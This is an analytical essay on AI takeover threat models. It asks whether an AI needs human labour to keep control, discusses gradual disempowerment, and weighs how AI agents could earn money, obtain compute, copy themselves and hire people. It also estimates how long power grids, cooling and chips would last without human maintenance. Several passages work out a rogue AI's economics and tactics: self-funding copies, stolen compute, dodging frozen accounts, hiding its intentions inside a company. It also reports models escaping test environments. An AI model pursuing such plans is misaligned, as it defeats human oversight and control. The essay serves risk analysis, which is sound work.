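Refusing to work can also harm workers and their neighbours. A power engineer who walks out loses their wages, and a colleague may keep the turbines running anyway. If the whole crew walks out, homes and hospitals may lose power along with the data centres.

During the German occupation of the Netherlands, the Existential Risk Observatory's own example, Dutch railway workers kept the trains running for more than four years after the surrender of 1940. They went on strike in September 1944, when their government in exile called on them to help an Allied advance, and the occupiers brought in German railway staff. An AI without robots would have no such staff of its own, so a similar strike could hurt it more. But four years of cooperation would give an AI a long time to build robots. The forum essay on robotic infrastructure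 allows about one year for that.

Human leverage is therefore a greater obstacle to keeping control than to taking it. An AI that needed millions of willing workers would have to keep them fed, paid and reasonably safe, at least until it had machines that could do their jobs.

### Does lasting control require self-sufficiency?

Multiplier's research note takes the firmer position that self-sufficiency "is a prerequisite for any durable AI takeover" and attributes the argument to Cotra. Its reason is that an AI undermines its own survival if it compromises the people who maintain it.

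Cotra's own claim is narrower than Multiplier's summary, which on its own might lead readers to conclude that a lasting takeover is impossible while AI needs people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra makes self-sufficiency a condition for killing every last person, but thinks that AI systems might keep "robust control" of the world without it. In the debate with Lee, she again connects full self-sufficiency with extinction and suggests that weaker milestones may be more useful for policy.

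The note's reasoning does not establish the stronger claim either. An AI that harms its maintainers may harm itself, but it can control people while leaving them able to work. Human dynasties have lasted for centuries while depending entirely on farmers and soldiers.

The note argues more convincingly that an AI army able to reach remote islands, maintain itself and operate without human cooperation would face far fewer obstacles than an AI working through people. Self-sufficiency would make control more secure, and an AI already in power would have a strong reason to pursue it. But none of this shows that the AI would lose control before becoming self-sufficient.

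### Losing control by handing it over

AI systems might also gain control without any of them trying to. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. People and institutions hand more and more decisions to AI, usually because it is cheaper or better, until they can no longer take those decisions back.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. They think it may matter even more that these systems cannot run without human work. Companies need people as workers and as customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output.

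If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to a faster rival. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits may become like an oil state, which can be less attentive to its citizens. Attempts to fix one problem can worsen another. For instance, if the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they become dependent on it at the same time as it stops needing them.

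Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

Nobody has to rebel or be deceived for this to happen. It becomes a takeover, in the sense of AI gaining control against human wishes, if people want their power back and cannot get it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss could be effectively irreversible.

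Much of this process doesn't require robots. AI systems could make investment decisions, draft laws and manage companies while people did all the physical work. But the argument depends on institutions needing people less, and they would still need people to some extent if mines, power grids and armies ran on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues describe the threat of revolution as a last check on governments, and they expect AI surveillance and autonomous military units to weaken it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, writes that the system needs people to do the work for now, but "Later, it won't." People could therefore lose much of their influence before robots replaced them, but absolute disempowerment seems to require machines that can do most physical work.

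Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the pressures that would speed up the loss of control but leave out those that would slow it, such as people noticing, arguing and organising. Laws and institutions also differ between the United States, China and the European Union, so he expects their paths to diverge and doubts that the loss would be permanent and worldwide. He criticises them for giving little attention to revolt and assuming that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it. That assumption matters less if the loss is only relative, since comfortable people may see little reason to revolt.

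In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI must gain power as it becomes more capable. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but say that people decide how much authority to give AI. An AI would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. People could limit its access, audit its work, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

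Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on a person approving every decision. They concede that such approval tends to become a formality or to lose out to a less safe competitor. Kulveit and colleagues worry about much the same competitive pressure, but they think companies that give AI more authority will win, while Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

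Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggest that both can happen. They find that the safer self-driving car companies have done better. Waymo leads, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. Market forces have not prevented harm from social media, partly because that harm is hard to trace to a particular product. A gradual loss of human influence would be even harder to trace, which makes social media the more worrying precedent. Their essay also leaves out military AI, although armed forces are where human refusal has been most important as a check on governments.

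Their preferred defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that governments have invested too little in it. Resilience against a takeover would include workers who could still run essential systems without AI, just as the Ukrainian utility workers bypassed their computers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies and individuals may stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to replace those skills. People could then lose the ability to take back control by hand years before any robot was ready to do the work.

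## How far can AI systems get money, computers and hired labour on their own?

An AI that ruled through human workers would have to pay most of them. If a company or government had already put it in charge, it could spend that organisation's money. An AI acting alone, against its developers' wishes, would have to find its own money, computing power and labour. It would not need a robot body to do this. AI systems in late 2026 can do a lot of paid computer work, though their record of running businesses is much weaker.

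### Doing paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. It uses 240 projects, mostly collected from professionals on freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The projects took professionals 29 hours on average. The median price was $200, but a few large commissions raised the average to $633.

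When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Evaluators judged nearly half of all the AI work to be of poor quality and over a third of it to be incomplete, including eight-second videos for clients who had asked for eight minutes.

Scores then rose quickly. Within eight months, Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8 per cent of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, 13 months after AI agents had failed almost every project, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 per cent.

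An AI that can complete two projects in five would not necessarily earn an income. Every project in the index comes with a client, a finished brief and a price, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, agree terms, ask about gaps in the brief and collect the money. The index also excludes projects that involve dealing with the client, working in a team or doing physical work. An agent faces no penalty for failing a project in the test, but a real client might refuse to pay and warn others.

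AI agents also have trouble telling when they have failed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, and tuned it on older models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of the work by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while people passed only 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model. A human freelancer who can't animate turns down animation jobs, but an AI that can't recognise its own bad work will spend money on jobs it is going to fail.

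Tests of ordinary office work point the same way. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. Epoch later tried six models, including Fable 5.2, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

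Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he deliberately excludes interacting with other people, which takes up much of the day in a small business.

### Running a business

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup in San Francisco, has tested this more directly. It signed a three-year lease on a shop, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras. By August 2026 the shop, Andon Market, had made sales but no profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

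Luna needed a lot of help with the dismissal in that headline. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to check its policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

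The shop may not be a fair test of whether an AI can run a business at a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except to advertise Andon Labs. Luna also runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than Fable 5.2. Still, the shop does not seem to have improved much over the summer. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported no customers and fast-growing losses.

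Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. Business boomed in the first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Two weeks is too short to tell regular customers from curious visitors, and a busy café can still lose money.

People may also talk an AI out of its assets. In an earlier experiment, Andon Labs helped set up an AI-run vending machine, which went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded it to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot. The reporters did it for a story, but an AI with a large balance and no legal protection would attract people who wanted to keep what they took.

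### Getting computers

To make more copies of itself, an AI would need more computers, which it might buy, borrow or steal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the relevant skills with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests break software self-copying into stages. A model must obtain its own weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machines and keep its access to them. The tasks include buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers.

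The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and keeping access afterwards.

The institute thought that these models would probably fail in real conditions, because the tests are simplified and a real attempt would require several steps in a row without anyone noticing. Moderate progress on the separate skills can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole sequence. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four stages, and one failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per stage, it would complete them 66 per cent of the time.

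AI systems have probably become better at getting money, computers and hired labour on their own since October 2025, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute, which covered models released up to that month, found no evidence that models tried to copy themselves unprompted.

In 2026, AI companies had trouble containing their models. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. Reuters reported in December that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments during the year. These incidents are evidence about containment more than about self-copying, because a model that reaches the internet still has to get its weights out and find somewhere to run them.

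Developers keep the weights of their strongest models on guarded servers, so stealing them is the hardest part of making a copy. Open-weight models can skip this step because anyone can download them. The UK AI Security Institute put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so within a year an open model may be able to do whatever the best closed models can do today.

### Hiring people

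An AI with money can in principle hire people for whatever it can't do itself. RentAHuman, a website that two software developers launched in February 2026, is meant for this. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and AI agents search the listings, assign tasks and pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a joke. By July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) treated it as a real platform that raised a legal problem.

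The site's publicity is much more impressive than the evidence of work done. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims on the company's page at the startup investor Y Combinator that it reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. If both figures are right, the site earns four cents per user per month. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reports that when the site earlier claimed more than 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A reporter who offered his services for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

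Gadget Review found that an advertisement offering $40 to collect a parcel from a post office drew 30 applicants, but nobody had completed the job. Enough people were willing to take orders from software, so the problem lay somewhere in the hiring. Perhaps no applicant was chosen, the instructions were unclear, or the advertisement was never a serious attempt to get the parcel.

Andon Market is the better-documented example of an AI getting people to do physical work. Its employees stock shelves and serve customers for the AI manager that hired them. But Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The employees can trust the arrangement because a company backs it. An AI acting alone would have no such backing unless it created a company through a person or deceived an existing one.

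JURIST points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can hire. A worker cheated by an AI therefore has nobody obvious to sue, and the AI cannot sue a worker who takes the money and disappears. The AI could withhold payment until it sees a photograph of the finished job, which might be enough for a parcel delivery. This would work much less well for a month of construction, when the builders want money for materials in advance.

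### When could copies pay for more copies?

A population of AI copies can grow from its own earnings only if each copy earns more than it spends. For freelance work, the condition is

*p × v > c + w*

where *p* is the chance that a client accepts the work, *v* is the price, *c* is the cost of computing per attempt and *w* is the cost of any hired labour.

The results below are rough estimates based on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, and the estimates apply the same figure to Fable 5.2. They assume that every attempt has a client who pays in full for acceptable work and nothing otherwise.

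| Case | Expected income per attempt | Computing | Hired labour | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, average price ($633) | $100 | $150 | $0 | −$50 |
| Fable 5.2, average price ($633) | $261 | $150 | $0 | +$111 |
| Fable 5.2, price of the jobs Manus completed ($287) | $118 | $150 | $0 | −$32 |
| Fable 5.2, median price ($200) | $83 | $150 | $0 | −$67 |
| Fable 5.2, median price, cheaper computing | $83 | $27 | $0 | +$56 |
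| Fable 5.2, average price, two hours of hired help at $50 | $261 | $150 | $100 | +$11 |

At the average price, an agent breaks even at a success rate of 24 per cent, so Fable 5 would lose money and Fable 5.2 would make a profit. But agents may not succeed equally often on cheap and expensive jobs. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned only 1.2 per cent of the money available ($1,720 of $143,991), or about $287 for each of the roughly six projects it completed. If Fable 5.2 also did best on cheaper jobs, it could still lose money.

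The cost of computing matters just as much. The $150 is a limit that most projects finished without reaching. The lower figure of $27 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which measured the model's average cost at maximum effort on a set of benchmark tasks. Those tasks took 44 minutes each, while the freelance projects could run for up to 24 hours, so a project probably cost between $27 and $150.

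If the copies do make a profit, they could multiply quickly. Suppose each copy attempts one project a day and keeps $111. After 30 days it has about $3,300, and a new copy's first 30 days of computing cost $4,500. The population could then grow by about three-quarters a month, doubling in under six weeks. Labour costs could slow this growth a great deal without stopping it. If every project also needed $100 of hired help, the profit would fall to $11, funding a new copy would cost $7,500, and doubling would take about 16 months.

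Both estimates assume that prices will hold, which is doubtful. If an AI can do a $633 job for $150, so can any freelancer with a subscription to the same model, and clients will soon refuse to pay $633. Mazeika and colleagues expected this and defined "autoflation" to measure how far AI reduces the cost of completing all their projects. For many tasks, the work is already worth less than the computing it requires, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that many "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". Better models do not guarantee that a population of copies could support itself on its earnings, because its competitors would be using them too. An AI would have a more lasting advantage if it were much more capable than anything its competitors could buy.

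Theft changes the calculation more than any improvement in skill. With stolen computing, the computing cost *c* falls to nearly zero, and even Fable 5's 15.8 per cent success rate on $200 jobs would leave an average of about $32 per attempt. The prototype virus used stolen computing in this way, spreading by means of hacked computers. However, the strongest models need many powerful processors, most of which are in data centres whose owners monitor their use, so stealing enough to run a large population of these models would be harder than stealing enough for a virus.

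### Frozen accounts, rented computers and full order books

An AI acting alone would depend on other people for continued access to all these resources. A bank can freeze an account while it checks who owns it. The AI could avoid banks by using stablecoins, but the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them too. A cloud provider can close an account in minutes, and the owner of a hacked computer can unplug it. Any of them could act because of an unpaid invoice or a suspicious login, without knowing that they are dealing with a rogue AI.

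An AI could spread its money and copies among many accounts, so that losing one would matter little. It would then have to pass many more identity checks, probably with the help of more people, any of whom might steal from it or report it. Companies may be making the financial part easier. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly available tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading data.

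Most of these obstacles disappear if the AI works through a legitimate company. Luna has a lease, a card and a staff because Andon Labs signed the papers. An AI with the same authority over a large firm could pay thousands of people and would only have to hide its intentions. This is a more plausible way to acquire a workforce than running many self-employed copies, and it would work even if the AI were no better than a human manager.

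A rich AI could hire people faster than it could get robots. It could hire an electrician this week, but it could buy only robots that existing factories had already made or had the capacity to make. A very large order would raise prices and take robots away from other customers, who would want to know who was buying them. The AI could pay for new factories, but people would have to build and equip them first. Until then, it would depend mainly on hired people for physical work.

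## What would fail if people stopped maintaining the machines that run AI?

As long as an AI has to hire people for physical work, its hardware will keep running only if they keep showing up. Suppose everyone in the AI production chain stops work on the same day, no robots replace them, and the power stations, data centres and chip factories are left switched on and undamaged. A data centre needs electricity, cooling, networks and working processors, so it will stop when the first of these fails.

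How soon the power fails depends on why people stop working. Engineers going on strike could shut their power stations down safely before leaving, and the data centres would lose grid power that day. If the engineers all died suddenly, the plants would keep running until something went wrong that needed a person.

### Power stations and the grid

Power station staff move fuel, answer alarms and repair what breaks. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, by a power engineer named Una, estimates how long North American plants would last without staff. At a typical coal plant, bulldozers push coal onto a conveyor that fills bunkers holding 8 to 24 hours of fuel, and an operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Other plants need less attention.

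| Type of plant | Likely running time with nobody there | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | Unanswered alarms, empty bunkers |
| Gas | 1–3 days | Falling pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A problem that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days to weeks | Equipment failure |

The grid as a whole would fail sooner than most of these plants, because each failure puts more strain on the rest. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When a plant drops out, the remaining generators slow down, and if they slow too much, they disconnect to protect themselves. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how the Texas grid's frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to below 59.4 during the winter storm of February 2021, before operators could disconnect enough customers. In the blackout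 of August 2003, more than 265 North American power plants went down within a few hours, even though their operators were at work. But the operators managed to isolate a large area of western New York, which kept its power and later helped to restart the rest.

Una guesses that with nobody to do this, scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours, most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24, and only a few isolated sites would still have power after a week. The grid could not repair itself. Automatic switches can restore a line after a brief fault, but Hackaday's *When The Grid Goes Dark* (2017) explains that after a lasting one, technicians have to clear the fault and close the breaker by hand.

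These times are the judgement of one engineer, Una, who wrote when coal supplied about half of US electricity. Coal now supplies less than a fifth and gas about two-fifths, so fewer plants would run out of fuel on the first day, but more would depend on pipeline pressure. Wind, solar and batteries have also grown a lot. A modern grid might last somewhat longer than a day, but the gas plants would still limit it to a few days.

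An AI with access to the control systems could keep the power on much longer than if the control rooms were empty. Companies already run many dams, wind farms and solar farms remotely. Una writes that human operators with some warning would cut off whole districts to reduce demand, split the grid into islands so that one failure could not spread, and disable alarms that might shut a plant down unnecessarily. This is largely computer work. A nuclear plant could then run for perhaps a year or more before it needed refuelling, and a dam could run until an essential part wore out. Coal plants would gain much less because, although they keep 45 to 60 days' worth of coal in the yard, they need someone to move it with a bulldozer.

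A nuclear plant with nobody on site would probably not run for a year. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the French utility EDF said that its reactors could run for three months with a quarter fewer staff, but for only two to three weeks with 40 per cent fewer, as Mallet reported for Reuters. Reactors must close if the number of trained staff falls below a minimum, according to Petroleum Economist's *Covid-19 strains French nuclear model* (2020). This is a safety rule, and a reactor would not physically stop the moment its staff fell below the minimum. But the staff also have duties beyond monitoring the reactor. In the United States, control room operators often belong to the plant's fire brigade, according to the US nuclear regulator's *Information Notice No. 91-77*.

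Regulators have not planned for a complete loss of staff. In 2020, the NRC told plant operators that its rules on working hours did not account for even a sudden, long-lasting staff shortage, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC grants work hour exemptions to nuclear plants*. Even for new types of reactor, the US federal code (eCFR) requires the owner to keep its approved staff until the fuel has been permanently removed from the reactor.

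### Backup power at the data centre

When the grid fails, batteries keep a typical data centre running for a few minutes while diesel generators start. CISA (2023), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, advises critical sites to keep about three days of fuel as a basic level of protection. After that, the generators need fuel deliveries to keep running.

A large AI site that uses a gigawatt would need 72 million kilowatt-hours to run for three days. A litre of diesel yields roughly four kilowatt-hours, so the site would burn about 18 million litres, or about 500 tanker loads. It is more likely to switch off most of its processors and use the fuel to keep a small part running.

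Some AI companies now generate their own electricity, but whether this would help depends on the source. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) mentions that xAI reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas turbines in Memphis. Those turbines would stop when the gas pipeline lost pressure. Solar panels with enough batteries would be much better, because the panels need no fuel and typically last 25 to 30 years.

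Data centres in orbit would need even less from people. They would get nearly constant sunlight and radiate their heat into space. Companies have already put a few AI processors into orbit, though Forethought doubts that orbital data centres will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, and Pecht (2026) adds that their reliability problems remain unresolved. An orbital data centre could keep running after the power grid failed, until the satellite or its processors stopped working.

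### Cooling and networks

Nearly all the electricity a processor uses turns into heat, so a densely packed data hall would overheat within minutes if the pumps and fans stopped. Modern processors slow down at around 83 to 85°C, according to Forethought, and switch off if they get much hotter. A cooling failure would therefore stop an AI quickly, even if it did little permanent damage.

Cooling rarely fails while people clean the filters, treat the water, and repair the pumps and leaks. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to a training job at Meta, and cooling caused only 2 of them. But Meta has maintenance staff, so we can't infer from this how long the cooling would last without them. It would probably fail gradually as filters clogged and water evaporated, and an AI could delay the failure by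 running fewer processors.

Network equipment would last longer. At Alibaba, 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month, and 0.051 per cent of the switches crash or have a critical error, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At those rates, about 97 per cent of both would still be working after five years without repairs. Alibaba also connects each server to two switches, so the failure of one link or switch doesn't cut the server off.

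Connections between cities are more fragile, because the exchanges and cable stations along the route also need power. An AI trying to run a distant dam could lose contact with it while both the dam and the data centre still worked.

### How long the chips would last

A processor that fails during training often works again after the job is restarted. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 per cent in a smaller study with 256 processors. The number of interruptions therefore overstates how many processors an AI would permanently lose.

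The usual baseline for failure rates is Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a job on up to 16,384 processors had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, including 148 from faulty processors and 72 from the memory attached to them. At that rate, failures of these two kinds would affect about 9 per cent of the processors in a year.

In Meta's more recent figures, reported by Salpekar and colleagues, a job on about 32,000 processors had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 during the Llama 3 run. Faults in the processors and their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. With eight processors to a server, those faults come to about 3.3 per cent of processors a year. Part of the improvement came from quickly isolating faulty processors.

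Other operators have had worse results. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had a monthly hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent, and that many of the failures had to be repaired by the manufacturer. New designs can be especially unreliable. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day on a system of just over 1,600 newly introduced AI chips. On a rough comparison, that is about twelve times as many per chip as in Meta's recent job.

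If a share *f* of chips fails permanently each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is

*(1 − f)^t*

The table applies this formula to three of the failure rates, treating every failure as permanent.

| Failure rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% a year (Salpekar and colleagues) | 97% | 85% | 71% |
| 9% a year (Llama 3) | 91% | 62% | 39% |
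| 2% a month (IBM's lower figure) | 78% | 30% | 9% |

Forethought uses the middle rate for data centres in orbit, where nobody can replace a broken chip, and calculates the same loss of about 38 per cent over five years.

The formula assumes that a chip is equally likely to fail in every year of its life, which is only roughly true. Old chips may wear out faster, but there is evidence that many chips last longer than the five to seven years that AI Impacts estimates. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites Google's claim to have eight-year-old AI chips in constant use. It also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 processors, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Companies often replace chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but an AI with no source of new chips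 would keep the old ones.

The best long-term data come from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 graphics processors. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 per cent of the processors survived for three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent of those nearest the cold air were still working, but for those furthest from it Goedecke gives only a lower bound of 60 per cent. By the formula, under 2 per cent failed each year in the coolest positions and up to 8 per cent in the warmest. Poor cooling could therefore shorten the lives of chips long before it became bad enough to stop them altogether. *GPU lifetimes on Titan supercomputer* reports that Titan's operators also had to carry out three rounds of repairs to the processors' circuit boards and mountings, which nobody would do in an abandoned data centre.

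Even so, the chips would easily outlast the grid. If the grid failed after one day and the backup generators ran for three more, only about one chip in a thousand would have failed by the time the power ran out, at the Llama 3 rate. A solar farm with batteries might give the AI years, while more reliable chips would give it no extra time.

### What software can fix and what needs hands

Data centres already recover from many failures with little human help. During the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, Meta's staff had to intervene significantly by hand only three times. Software detected most faults, removed the affected machine and restarted the job. Meta has since developed a way to keep most of a job running while one part recovers. Salpekar and colleagues found that this could raise the share of training time spent usefully on about 100,000 processors from 44 to 80 per cent.

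Software also helps find the machines most likely to fail. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, studied a cluster of several thousand processors and found that the exact time of a failure is inherently hard to predict. But their system could rank the servers by risk, and 64 per cent of later failures occurred in the 5 per cent ranked riskiest. An AI could use such a ranking to move important work off the riskiest machines.

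Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes in detail a smaller cluster, with 504 of Nvidia's B200 processors in 63 servers. In 55 days it had 17 failures, of which 10 were identifiable processor faults. Eight of those required a processor reset or a server reboot, and the other two required only a restart of the program. The cluster's software made 12 series of automatic attempts to restart training, and four of the series succeeded. Manual recovery succeeded only one time in eight, although people may have handled harder cases.

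This kind of automation relies on spare machines, and Lablup's cluster had three spare servers. If each of the 17 failures had permanently disabled a server, the spares would have run out in about ten days. After that, each failure would have made the cluster smaller.

Processors in a server often share the work of running a single large model, so one failure may also make the others useless for that model unless the software can work around it. At the Llama 3 failure rate, the chance that all eight processors in a server survive a year without repair is 0.91⁸, or 47 per cent. An AI could rewrite its software to run on seven, or use the remaining processors for smaller models.

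Technicians also have to replace dead cards or return servers to their manufacturer. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes that this takes three to five days, but notes that the estimate may be too low for hardware in high demand. Even a fault that needs no new part can last a long time if nobody notices it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that one memory error on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, continued for 17 days during testing because no monitoring system prompted a reset.

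The same study suggests that the chips would not fail first. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, and processor errors caused none of them. The causes included network and file system faults, maintenance, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

### Why new chips are the hardest thing to replace

Chip factories would be among the first parts of the AI production chain to stop, because their production lines need constant power. The National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) lists them among the plants that operators must keep energised. But the lack of new chips would not affect the AI for years, since its existing chips would last much longer than the grid. If the AI solved the problem of power, making new chips would become its hardest problem.

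Lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, is the clearest example of AI Impacts' point about a few key firms at each step. The most advanced chips need machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells commercially. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, many from specialist suppliers. It makes light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, and it must align successive layers of a chip to within a few millionths of a millimetre. A robot that could only carry boxes and tighten bolts could not make one of the machine's mirrors.

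The materials are almost as demanding. Silicon for chips can contain no more than about one foreign atom per billion. Manufacturers melt it in crucibles lined with very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina. An AI that had the machines would still need mines, refineries and chemical plants to supply the materials.

Much of the knowledge is tacit, which is why Lee thinks restarting the factories without their staff could take decades. He was imagining the rest of humanity doing it, but an AI without people would not have those billions of people to do the work.

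Cotra's first reply is that companies will have trained AI on this work because it is profitable. That depends on how profitable it is, and Cotra and Lee disagree about this. Lee doubts that a factory would run much faster without its staff, because he thinks its routine tasks are probably automated already and people are there mostly to fix machines when something goes wrong. Cotra expects most of the profit to come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, already can't produce as many as AI companies want. Lee agrees that new factories would be very profitable, but suspects that building them is limited by expertise that is hard to write down. If he is right, companies have a strong reason to record that expertise but will find it difficult.

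The profit motive is also weaker further up the supply chain. The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that a chip factory relies on thousands of components and that there may be less reason to train an AI to make each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of these tasks, so her answer depends on those robots being able to learn unfamiliar work.

Her other reply, that a very capable AI could learn by trial and error, is plausible, but that would take time. A wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, usually spends around three months in an advanced factory, so a mistake in an early step may not show up until much later. Meanwhile, the AI's existing chips would keep failing. If the AI needed 20 years to restart production, about 15 per cent of them would be left at the Llama 3 failure rate, or 51 per cent at Meta's more recent rate. Lee's "decades" would therefore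 not necessarily be fatal to an AI that had reliable power and could manage with fewer chips.

An AI could also make simpler chips. People build supply chains to produce large numbers of chips cheaply, but an AI trying to survive would have different priorities. A participant in one forum discussion suggested that it could draw circuits with a beam of electrons instead of printing them with light. This is far too slow for companies to use in mass production, but the equipment may be much easier to make. The AI would still need pure materials, clean rooms and working tools, and its chips might be years behind the ones they replaced.

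It is uncertain how much of this work still depends on people, and data centre records cover only part of it. Meta's count of three manual interventions, for example, does not include every technician who replaced a faulty part, or the people who made the parts.

### Restarting industry from scrap

Some people think an AI could avoid most of these problems by scavenging. In the same discussion, one participant proposed that after a pandemic had killed nearly everyone, a single robot with a roomful of equipment and some rooftop solar panels might be enough to start again. Others preferred to begin with ten robots, or with a thousand found in a factory. The robots would build crude copies of themselves from car parts and other scrap, and the copies would build more until there were enough to restart industry.

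Scavenging would be most useful for chips. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 million processors remain, and the AI runs 1 million of them and stores the rest. If 9 per cent of the running processors fail each year, it needs 90,000 replacements annually, so the 11 million spares would last about 120 years if they did not deteriorate. In practice the spares would deteriorate, as would the power supplies and circuit boards around them. But the example suggests that an AI running a small fraction of the remaining chips could put off making new ones for decades, as long as it had robots to swap the parts.

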